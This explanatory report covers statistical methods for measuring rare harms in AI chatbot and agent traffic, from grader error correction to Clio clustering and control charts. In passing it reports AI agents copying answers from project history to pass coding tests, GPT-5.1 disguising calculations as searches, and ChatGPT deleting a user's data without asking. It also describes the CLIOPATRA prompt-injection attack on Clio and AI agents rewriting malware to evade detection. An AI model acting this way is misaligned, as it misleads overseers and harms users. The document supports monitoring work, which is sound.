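Reading enough random conversations takes so much work that providers would like to use the number the grader flags across all traffic. That number includes false alarms and leaves out the cases the grader missed. Medical screening tests have the same problem, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978.

Let *q* be the share of conversations that the grader flags. As before, *p* is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The flagged conversations are the real cases that the grader catches plus the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

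*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Rearranging this gives the prevalence:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a grader's labels for AI responses with human labels. Of 5,000 decisions, 146 (2.9%) were about content that people had labelled harmful. The grader caught 70 of these, missed 76 and wrongly flagged 233 others, so it flagged 6.1% in all. It was right about whether content was harmful about 94% of the time, yet it made harmful content look twice as common as it was. With the grader's recall of 47.9% and false positive rate of 4.8%, the formula corrects the 6.1% to 2.9%. This result is guaranteed because both error rates come from the same 5,000 decisions, and the difficulty is in applying those rates to new data.

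In the earlier example with 10 million conversations, the grader flagged 10,899 of them, or 0.10899%. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the formula gives:

(0.10899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%

This is 1 in 10,000, the correct answer. But the analyst has to know the false positive rate almost exactly, because the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers:

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
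|---|---|
| 0.09% | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| 0.10% | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 0.11% | −0.1 in 10,000 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. An analyst will know that a negative estimate is wrong, because a rate can't be below zero, but will probably report a doubled estimate of 2.1 in 10,000.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that the raw flagged rate is too high when the thing being counted is rare and too low when it is common. For the grader in the example, the crossover is at a prevalence of about 1%. They also give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is:

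[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*N* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ ] / (*r* − *f*)²

*N* is the number of conversations that the grader checks, *m*₀ is the number of harmless conversations used to measure its false positive rate, and *m*₁ is the number of bad ones used to measure its recall. Suppose *N* is 10 million, *m*₀ is 50,000 and *m*₁ is 200. The middle term then accounts for over 99% of the variance, and the 95% interval runs from below zero to about 4 in 10,000. Labelling more bad conversations would hardly narrow it. To cut the margin of error to 20% of the estimate, the provider would have to measure the false positive rate on about 12 million harmless conversations, which is more than all the traffic in the example.

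The correction works much better for common problems. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a grader with far worse error rates (90% recall and a 30% false positive rate) flags 30% of items, and about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. They recommend first labelling about ten good and ten bad items, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two.

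*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to calculate such an interval without a formula. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers used a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the answer varies. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, redrew GPT-5.4's error rates and recalculated the corrected rate of similar pairs. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. They resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper may be alike, and a provider could resample whole users for the same reason.

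In that study, the grader got three of 94 dissimilar pairs wrong, so its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. That may be good enough if a third of all pairs are similar, but it would be useless for a problem that affects one conversation in 10,000.

### Reading flags and weighting the results

The provider can avoid most of this difficulty by having people read a random sample of the flags. This measures the grader's precision on the same traffic that the analyst wants to describe. The real cases among the flags make up a share *q* × precision of all conversations, and they are also a share *r* of all real cases. Therefore:

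*p* = *q* × precision / *r*

If people read 1,000 of the 10,899 flags, they should find about 83 real cases, a precision of 8.3%. The estimated prevalence is 1.0 in 10,000, with an interval of about 0.8 to 1.2. Reading the 1,000 flags takes 83 hours, compared with 83,000 hours to get an equally narrow interval from a random sample of all conversations.

The estimate still depends on recall, which can't be measured from the flags. If the grader's recall is 60% instead of 90%, the prevalence is 1.5 in 10,000. That is a serious error, but a small mistake can't make the estimate negative or increase it tenfold.

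To check for missed cases, people have to read some unflagged conversations too. It would be wasteful to pick these evenly, since a conversation that almost reached the threshold is more likely to be bad than one that scored close to zero. The analyst can divide the traffic into groups, called strata, and sample the riskier ones more heavily. To undo the imbalance, each stratum's rate counts in proportion to its share of the traffic:

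*p* = sum over all strata of (stratum's share of traffic × rate found in its sample)

The table applies this to the 10 million conversations, using the thresholds from the previous section. The problem counts are invented but typical of what readers would find.

| Grader's score | Conversations | Read | Problems found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or higher | 10,899 | 1,000 | 83 | 905 |
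| 0.50 to 0.80 | 90,071 | 3,000 | 3 | 90 |
| Below 0.50 | 9,899,030 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 995 cases, or 1.0 in 10,000. Without the weights, an analyst would divide 86 problems by 5,000 conversations and get 1.7%, which is about 170 times too high.

The estimate is weakest in the bottom row. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 1,000 conversations is consistent with a rate as high as 0.3%, which would be almost 30,000 cases in 9.9 million conversations. Each conversation read in this stratum represents 9,900, so finding a single case would have increased the estimate elevenfold. To limit the possible missed cases to 100, people would have to read about 300,000 low-scoring conversations and find nothing. In practice, a provider has to rely on tests of the grader's recall, user reports and other indirect evidence for this part of the traffic.

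The same caution applies to a grader's accuracy on an unbalanced sample. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations, a grader agreed with a human annotator on 92.4% of labels. The researchers had deliberately selected risky responses and warn that this figure is not the grader's accuracy across the population.

### Prediction-powered inference

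A newer method combines many grader labels with a smaller set of human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for any machine-learning system, and they make no assumption about how accurate the system is. The grader labels a large set of conversations. People then label a small random sample from the same traffic, which the grader has also labelled. The difference between the two on the small sample serves as an estimate of the grader's overall bias:

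*p* = grader's rate on the large set − (grader's rate − human rate, both on the small sample)

Suppose a grader checks a million conversations for unhelpful medical advice and flags 11.7%. People label 1,000 random conversations and find the problem in 104 (10.4%). The grader correctly flags 94 of these and wrongly flags 27 others, so it flags 12.1% of the sample, 1.7 percentage points more than the human rate. Subtracting this difference from 11.7% gives a corrected estimate of 10.0%.

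The 95% interval is 8.8% to 11.2%. Human labels alone would give 10.4%, with an interval of 8.5% to 12.3%. Combining the grader's labels with the human labels gives the same precision as about 2,500 human labels, so people have about 1,500 fewer conversations to read. This works because the grader and the human readers agree on most conversations, and the differences between their labels vary less than the human labels do.

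For rare problems, this advantage disappears. In the 10-million example, the provider would do better to ignore the grader. The grader wrongly flags about ten conversations for every one that has the problem, so disagreements are about ten times as common as real cases. Formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, imply that basic prediction-powered inference would give about ten times the variance of human labels alone, and therefore an interval about three times as wide.

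A tuned version called PPI++ reduces the grader's influence when its labels are unhelpful. It multiplies both of the grader's rates by a number λ. When λ is 0, the method uses only human labels, and when λ is 1, it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and that a good choice keeps the variance no higher than with human labels alone. In the 10-million example, the best λ is about 0.08 and the variance falls by only 7%, so people still need to read about a million random conversations for a precise answer. For a problem this rare, choosing carefully which conversations people read helps far more.

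### When the grader's error rates change

Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when samples are large and the human-labelled conversations are a random sample of the traffic. Lee and colleagues, who use the Rogan–Gladen correction, accept that it can have a higher variance, but point out that it still works if the labelled set has a different mix of bad and harmless conversations than the traffic. For example, a provider can use a test set of 500 bad conversations and 500 harmless ones for the Rogan–Gladen correction, but not for prediction-powered inference.

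The Rogan–Gladen method instead needs the grader's error rates to be the same on the labelled set and on real traffic, but they may differ. A grader tested on English conversations could raise more false alarms in Hindi, and one tested before exam season could mistake a surge in toxicology questions for harmful requests. As the 10-million example shows, a tiny increase in the false positive rate can make the problem appear to have doubled.

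The same assumption can cause problems when a provider compares two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when an analyst measures a grader's error rates once and uses them for both models. The correction divides by Youden's *J*, which is the grader's recall minus its false positive rate. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. When *J* is low, a small mistake in the grader's error rates has a large effect on the corrected estimate.

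In Fiedler's simulations, one model was truly five percentage points more accurate than the other. When *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared error rates gave worse results than not correcting. Fiedler also tested real answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard set of exam questions. One grader had a *J* of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, and a comparison using shared error rates identified the wrong model as better with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before trusting a comparison, but sharing the labels then saves much less work.

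These experiments concern correct and incorrect exam answers, which are far more common than dangerous conversations. But the problem also applies to safety measurements. If a new model learns to add a sympathetic sentence and a crisis line to every reply, a grader may miss faults it would have caught in the old model's blunter replies. The measured failure rate would then fall further than the real one.

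### OpenAI's mental health estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental health problems. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, which allows a conversion into people:

| What the conversations indicate | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | People per week |
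|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.05%* | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

*The message figure for suicide uses a broader definition, as described in the previous section.

These conversions are approximate. A published figure of 0.07% could have been anything from 0.065% to 0.075% before rounding, or 520,000 to 600,000 people. The groups also overlap, because some users show signs of more than one problem. The total number of people in these groups could be as low as 1.2 million, if everyone in the smaller groups also belongs to the largest, or nearly 3 million, if nobody belongs to more than one.

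News coverage can easily get such figures wrong. Futurism's *By the Numbers* reported that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, twice what the published rate implies, possibly because it added the group with emotional attachment. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* wrote that "millions of people" were sending messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. That is correct only if few people belong to both groups.

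OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It also says that small differences in measurement can have a significant effect when the conversations are so rare. Readers can't judge the size of that effect from the published post, because it doesn't include confidence intervals, the graders' recall or false positive rate, or the number of conversations people read.

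OpenAI doesn't say whether or how it corrected its rates, which matters because the psychosis figure for messages is only 0.01%, the same as the prevalence in the 10-million example. If OpenAI counted flags and subtracted an estimated false positive rate, an error of 0.01 percentage points in that rate could have doubled the figure or reduced it to zero. If clinicians instead checked a random sample of the flags, the figure is much more reliable, though missed cases may still make it too low. The estimates are good evidence that these conversations happen on a large scale, but they give little indication of whether psychosis or mania affects 300,000 users a week or a million.

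### What a 65% reduction means

OpenAI also reported that a model update had reduced responses falling short of its standards. In production traffic, the rate fell by an estimated 65% for conversations about suicide and self-harm, 65% for challenging conversations about other mental health problems, and 80% for emotional reliance. The company didn't publish the rates before or after the update.

A reader can't tell from a percentage reduction alone how much risk remains. Suppose users send a million messages about suicide. A 65% reduction leaves 70,000 inadequate replies if 20% were inadequate before the update, but 3,500 if 1% were. An overseer might accept the second result but delay a release over the first. The figures also cover every reply that does "not fully comply" with OpenAI's policy, which could include both a slightly clumsy answer and encouragement to self-harm.

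The company's tests on deliberately difficult conversations can't fill the gap, because the mental health test in the previous section exaggerated the improvement and other tests understated it. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the failure rate on messages expressing an intent to self-harm fell by 47%, from 12.6% to 6.7%, while the failure rate in traffic for suicide and self-harm fell by 65%.

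Clinicians who rated the responses found smaller improvements, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers. But they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the traffic figures are relative to the August version of GPT-5. The gap between the two sets of percentages therefore doesn't measure the graders' errors.

Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who formerly led safety projects at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. A percentage reduction with no base rate is easy to publish because it shows the improvement but not how many failures remain. OpenAI did, however, publish the prevalence figures, which attracted plenty of unfavourable coverage.

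### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's later posts are mostly about how its models respond. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations but gave no new prevalence figures. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described changes that help ChatGPT notice when risk builds up over time. In September, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open set of tests developed with more than 80 mental health experts. Such tests can show whether a model answers a distressed user well, but not how many users are distressed.

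The first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, from October 2026, contains measurements from real traffic. According to 凤凰网, teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. Nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. Some would have stopped anyway, so the reminder's effect is unclear without a comparison group that didn't see one.

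OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. Applying the 2025 rate to a billion users would give 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. This assumes that the 200 million additional users resemble the earlier ones and that people use ChatGPT in the same way as a year ago. A new estimate from OpenAI might not show whether the rate has changed, since the company warned in 2025 that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

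## Finding problems that nobody listed in advance

A grader can only look for problems that someone has described to it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents fix known software faults. Some agents had copied the answer from the project's change history. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a grader, rated one such action as routine, and recognised the cheating only after the researchers gave it a report that described the trick.

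Providers can't write policies for problems they haven't thought of, so they also search their records without a list of problems to look for. Software groups similar records, or picks out those that differ from the rest, and people then check the results for anything worrying. This can reveal new kinds of problems, but it is a poor way to measure how common they are.

### How Clio groups conversations

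The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, designed it to show what people use Claude for without anyone reading their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. Extract attributes. A small language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Ordinary software records simpler attributes, such as the number of messages.
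2. Embed. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Cluster. An algorithm called k-means places *k* centres among the embeddings and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats until the groups settle. Analysts choose *k*, which can be in the thousands.
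4. Summarise. A stronger language model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. Arrange. The model groups the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down.

Clio removes private details at several stages. The models in steps 1 and 4 are instructed to leave them out, software drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model deletes any description that could identify a person or small group. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A language model did this classification, and it had classified 98% of a separate set of test examples correctly.

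Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, which is cheap enough to repeat often. Its broad headings can be vague, however. In one public dataset, a user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. Clio filed the request under technical guidance on language models, and at the top level under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An analyst has to look at the small clusters to learn anything about risk.

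### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 made-up conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known topics. It assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, covering 18 harmful topics such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think this was partly because Claude, which both wrote and processed the test conversations, tends to be evasive about such subjects.

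These figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations into known topics more than how well it finds new ones, because the researchers gave it the list of topics to match its small clusters to. When Clio generated its own headings, they judged the results sensible but didn't calculate an accuracy. Each topic also contained nearly 1,000 conversations on average, so the test doesn't show whether Clio would find a topic with only ten.

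Staff also checked 5,904 real assignments by hand and found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster. These tests covered only what conversations are about, so Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the figures for questions about how Claude behaved or how a user felt.

### What Anthropic found with it

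Clusters can reveal abuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's blog post about the system, reports that in September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines. No individual conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were making similar requests about the same topic. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic removed both groups of accounts.

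The company also runs Clio when unforeseen problems seem likely. It did so in October 2024, after launching a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, that its rules prohibited.

A third use is to check existing graders. Staff can use Clio to identify topics where a grader seems to do badly, and look for missed cases there rather than reading unflagged conversations at random. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71.

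The disagreements were more useful than the overall correlation. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and job seekers' CVs, probably because CVs contain personal details.

The 31% is not the classifiers' recall, since some of the role-play may have been within the rules. The method also treats Claude's score as the right answer, so it can't reveal a problem that both Claude and the classifiers miss. Claude's scores correlated well with people's (0.84), but on only 200 conversations.

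### How Clio has changed

Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" in August 2026. It had already used the system to study whether conversations weaken users' control over their own lives. In a pilot that spring, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions and received cluster descriptions and counts, each from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that results depend heavily on how a researcher words a question, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters.

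The appendix to that post gives several reasons not to estimate prevalence from clusters. If a question asks what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will name a fault even when there was none, unless it can answer "nothing notable". The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a label can sound worse than a typical conversation in the cluster. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. About 10% of conversations cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. Anthropic recommends counting with a grader that has fixed categories, and using clusters to understand what each category contains.

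Very small percentages need particular care. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and reported that about 0.002%, or five conversations, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. Even if all five labels were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0006% to 0.005%. A false positive rate of 1 in 50,000 would be enough to produce all five by mistake. The analysis is good evidence that such requests were rare on Claude's consumer app that week, but not that they were a fifth as common as requests for voting advice (0.01%).

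### OpenAI's search for worsening moods

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that starts from the user's reaction. Reasoning models review past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it, and first look for those in which the user's mood gets worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and quote the evidence. Finally, models group the diagnoses by theme.

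In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. A grader that read only the request and the code could easily have missed the mistake, because it became obvious only from the user's reply.

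In another case, a user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT wrote the message, although it had earlier advised against asking for money. The judge noticed the conversation only because the user's drafts described their own distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch because a calmer scammer might have gone unnoticed.

Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. That makes mood a useful place to start looking, but a weak filter. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. A judge that read only the conversations with a worsening mood would have to read 50 on average to find one violation, and would miss 82% of all violations. Length may also explain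 part of the link, because a longer conversation gives the user's mood more time to worsen and ChatGPT more time to violate the spec.

Like user ratings, the method can miss flattery and other faults that users enjoy or don't notice. For example, few users would have objected to "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while appearing to search.

Stronger judges did better. Sheahan tested three OpenAI models on conversations that human experts had rated for severity, from 0 for no problem to 7 for the worst. GPT-5's ratings were closest to the experts', followed by those of o3 and then o1, two older models. The order was the same for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

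F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The test set had a higher share of bad cases than production traffic, so the F1 scores would be lower in production. The ranking is still encouraging, because a provider can run a better judge over old conversations and find problems that earlier judges missed.

### Comparing groups of agent runs

Many agents work for hours without a user whose mood could change. Zhong and colleagues instead compare groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks. Their tool, Hodoscope, summarises each action so that the details of the task drop out, then embeds the summaries and plots them on a map. For each point on the map, it calculates:

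difference = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A reviewer looks at the areas where this difference is large. On Commit0, a programming test, one such area consisted of the model MiniMax-M2.5 copying the original code from the project's history. Nobody had reported this flaw in the test before. After the organisers fixed it, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

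Across three tests, Hodoscope led reviewers to a confirmed case within about four actions, 6 to 23 times faster than choosing actions at random. But random choice would have taken only 6 to 91 actions, so these problems were far more common than the one-in-10,000 cases in earlier examples. The runs also came from tests rather than production traffic. A provider could use the same method to compare a new model with its predecessor, but a fault they share wouldn't stand out.

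Having a language model summarise every action is also expensive. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a cheaper system that embeds the raw text of each step, clusters the embeddings, and uses a language model only to name the clusters from a small sample of steps. One aim is to find agents doing more than they were asked to, which may never produce an error message. Dar warns that clusters built from old runs can be misleading once agents' behaviour changes.

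Once people have found a new problem, they can describe it to an ordinary grader. Zhong and colleagues did this with cheating that Hodoscope had revealed, and weaker graders became somewhat better at detecting it.

### What a formal privacy guarantee costs

Clio's privacy protections rely partly on language models following instructions, and attackers can interfere with those instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom and wants to learn their illness. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the victim's and contain hidden instructions to reveal the illness. When the victim's conversation joins them, the cluster is just large enough for Clio to release a description. On a local copy of Clio with made-up medical chats, the attack revealed the illness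 in up to 65% of cases.

Anthropic considers such planting impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know when the company would sample conversations or what it would ask about them. It had privacy researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results, and they failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't adequately cover their attack. Even so, sampling is a strong defence. If Anthropic analyses one conversation in 1,000, the attacker has to plant about 49,000, and the victim's conversation still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The attack is a more serious threat to a provider that analyses all its traffic.

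Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the language models behave. It limits how much any one conversation can change the probability of any result:

probability with the conversation ≤ *e*^ε × probability without it + δ

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that meets this definition. The system adds random noise when it places the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system also adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each cluster's description using only the most common keywords.

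Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified, non-private version of Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations, and measured how many of the topics found by the simplified Clio were also found by Urania. The ε values in the table are sums of their settings and exclude the privacy loss from choosing the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | *e*^ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit | 91% |
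| Very low | 16 | 8.9 million | 72% |
| Low | 13 | 440,000 | 46% |
| Medium | 7 | 1,100 | 27% |
| High | 4 | 55 | 8% |

At the loosest setting, including one conversation could in theory make a result almost nine million times more likely, so the guarantee is very weak. The strictest setting gives meaningful protection but loses more than nine in ten topics, and the number of clusters falls from about 3,700 to 300. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so someone who has hundreds of them gets less protection.

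The lost topics may include the ones that matter most for safety. Between the "very low" and "low" settings, the number of clusters fell by 11%, but the share of topics found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the algorithm systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Unusual conversations are the most likely to be left out, since they form small clusters and may have no suitable keyword.

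The descriptions that remained were no worse than the non-private ones. A language model picked Urania's in 62–70% of comparisons, although it scored both kinds below 1.4 out of 5 on average. Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image generators for, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Losing rare topics matters much less for broad questions like that than in a search for dangerous misuse.

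### Problems too rare to form a cluster

Even without added noise, a minimum cluster size can hide a rare and serious problem. Suppose an analyst runs Clio on 250,000 conversations with a minimum of 50 per cluster. A problem that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations will appear about 25 times, too few for a cluster of its own. Clio will either drop those conversations or merge them into a larger cluster whose label may not mention the problem.

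A larger sample can help if many people have the problem. A million conversations would contain about 100 cases and cost roughly $490 to analyse at 2024 prices, though k-means would still have to put at least half of those cases in the same cluster. But no sample is large enough to reveal one person planning an attack, because each cluster must also include a minimum number of accounts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Rare problems will be even harder to find in studies by outside researchers, because Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially to protect privacy.

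Anthropic addresses this by using a different version of Clio for safety work. According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff can link the results of these runs to individual accounts, and only a small number of people may see them. Tamkin and colleagues report that safety runs also skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. When a research run finds misuse, Anthropic also passes the cluster descriptions to its safety staff.

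This reply is convincing for small groups of abusers, whose clusters staff can now see, but less so for a lone case. K-means assigns every conversation to some cluster, so one question about poisoning a neighbour could end up among a hundred about garden pesticides, under a label that describes the pesticides. A grader that scores each conversation separately is more likely to find it, provided someone has listed poisoning as a problem. Outside researchers receive only results with the minimum sizes applied, so they can't check whether the safety version finds the rare cases.

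### Investigating single accounts

Investigators can find problems that clustering misses by studying one account or a few linked accounts in detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

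One investigation concerned a suspected Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. Defenders who learn of this method know that blocking one version of the malware will gain them little time, which they could not have learned from even an accurate count of malicious requests.

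Another case involved criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys. For about three weeks, the criminals also attacked other organisations using an AI access key stolen from a victim. Requests made with a stolen key appear to the AI provider to come from the legitimate customer, so an analyst counting abusive accounts could mistake the victim for a criminal.

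Such investigations document cases and methods, and Anthropic says it used them to strengthen its safeguards, but they don't show how common misuse is. The company chose the most notable and novel cases and states that they "aren't typical misuse". It reports that AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes, but this may not be true of most cyber misuse of Claude, because operations run largely by AI are more notable and so more likely to be included.

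A lack of cases is equally hard to interpret. Only one case involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Better safeguards could explain this, but so could fewer users or attackers who hid more successfully. To tell these explanations apart, readers would need to know how many people used each model and how many accounts Anthropic investigated.

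## Telling a real change in risk from noise or a change in users

Suppose a provider's grader for a newly discovered problem finds about 100 cases a day, and one day it finds 118. The system may have become worse, the users may have changed, someone may have altered the grader, or the rise may be chance.

If cases occur independently of each other, the standard deviation of a daily count is about the square root of its average, so an average of 100 gives a standard deviation of about 10. A count of 118 or more will then occur about once every three weeks without any change in the system. Real counts usually vary more than this, because one user can produce several cases in a day and people use AI systems differently at weekends. It is therefore better to calculate the standard deviation from past counts and to compare Mondays with other Mondays.

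### Control charts and the cumulative sum

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart in the 1920s to show when a factory's output had really changed. The chart plots each day's figure between two limits, three standard deviations above and below the normal average. With an average of 100 cases and a standard deviation of 10, the limits are 70 and 130. For a rate with a normal value of *p*₀, measured on *n* conversations, they are:

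*p*₀ ± 3 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

If nothing changes, a count falls outside the limits about once in 370 days. But the chart is slow to show a small, lasting change. If the average rises from 100 to 110, it takes 44 days on average for a count to fall outside the limits.

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from day to day. The analyst first converts each count *x* into the number of standard deviations σ above the normal average μ, and then updates a running sum *C*:

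*y* = (*x* − μ) / σ

*C* today = max(0, *C* yesterday + *y* − *k*)

The allowance *k* keeps the sum from growing on ordinary days. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a run of good days can't offset a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a limit *h*, and a matching sum detects falls. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university slides, recommends setting *k* to half the shift the analyst wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, *k* is 0.5, and a common choice for *h* is 5.

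The run below uses random numbers from a textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, rescaled to an average of 100 cases a day. After day 7, the true average rises to 113.

| Day | Cases | *y* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 102 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 121 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 90 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 105 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 120 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
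| 9 | 119 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 119 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 11 | 111 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 114 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm on day 12, the fifth day after the change. No count comes near the control chart's limit of 130, and the highest one (121) occurs before the change.

The last day on which *C* was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began, and it helps staff work out which update caused the change. Here the estimate is day 7, which is correct, but one extra case on day 6 would have moved it back to day 1.

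The chapter also gives the average number of measurements before each chart raises an alarm:

| Rise in the average | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The control chart detects large changes slightly faster, so analysts often run both. These figures assume independent measurements and a known average, so a provider that estimates its average from a few weeks of data should expect different results.

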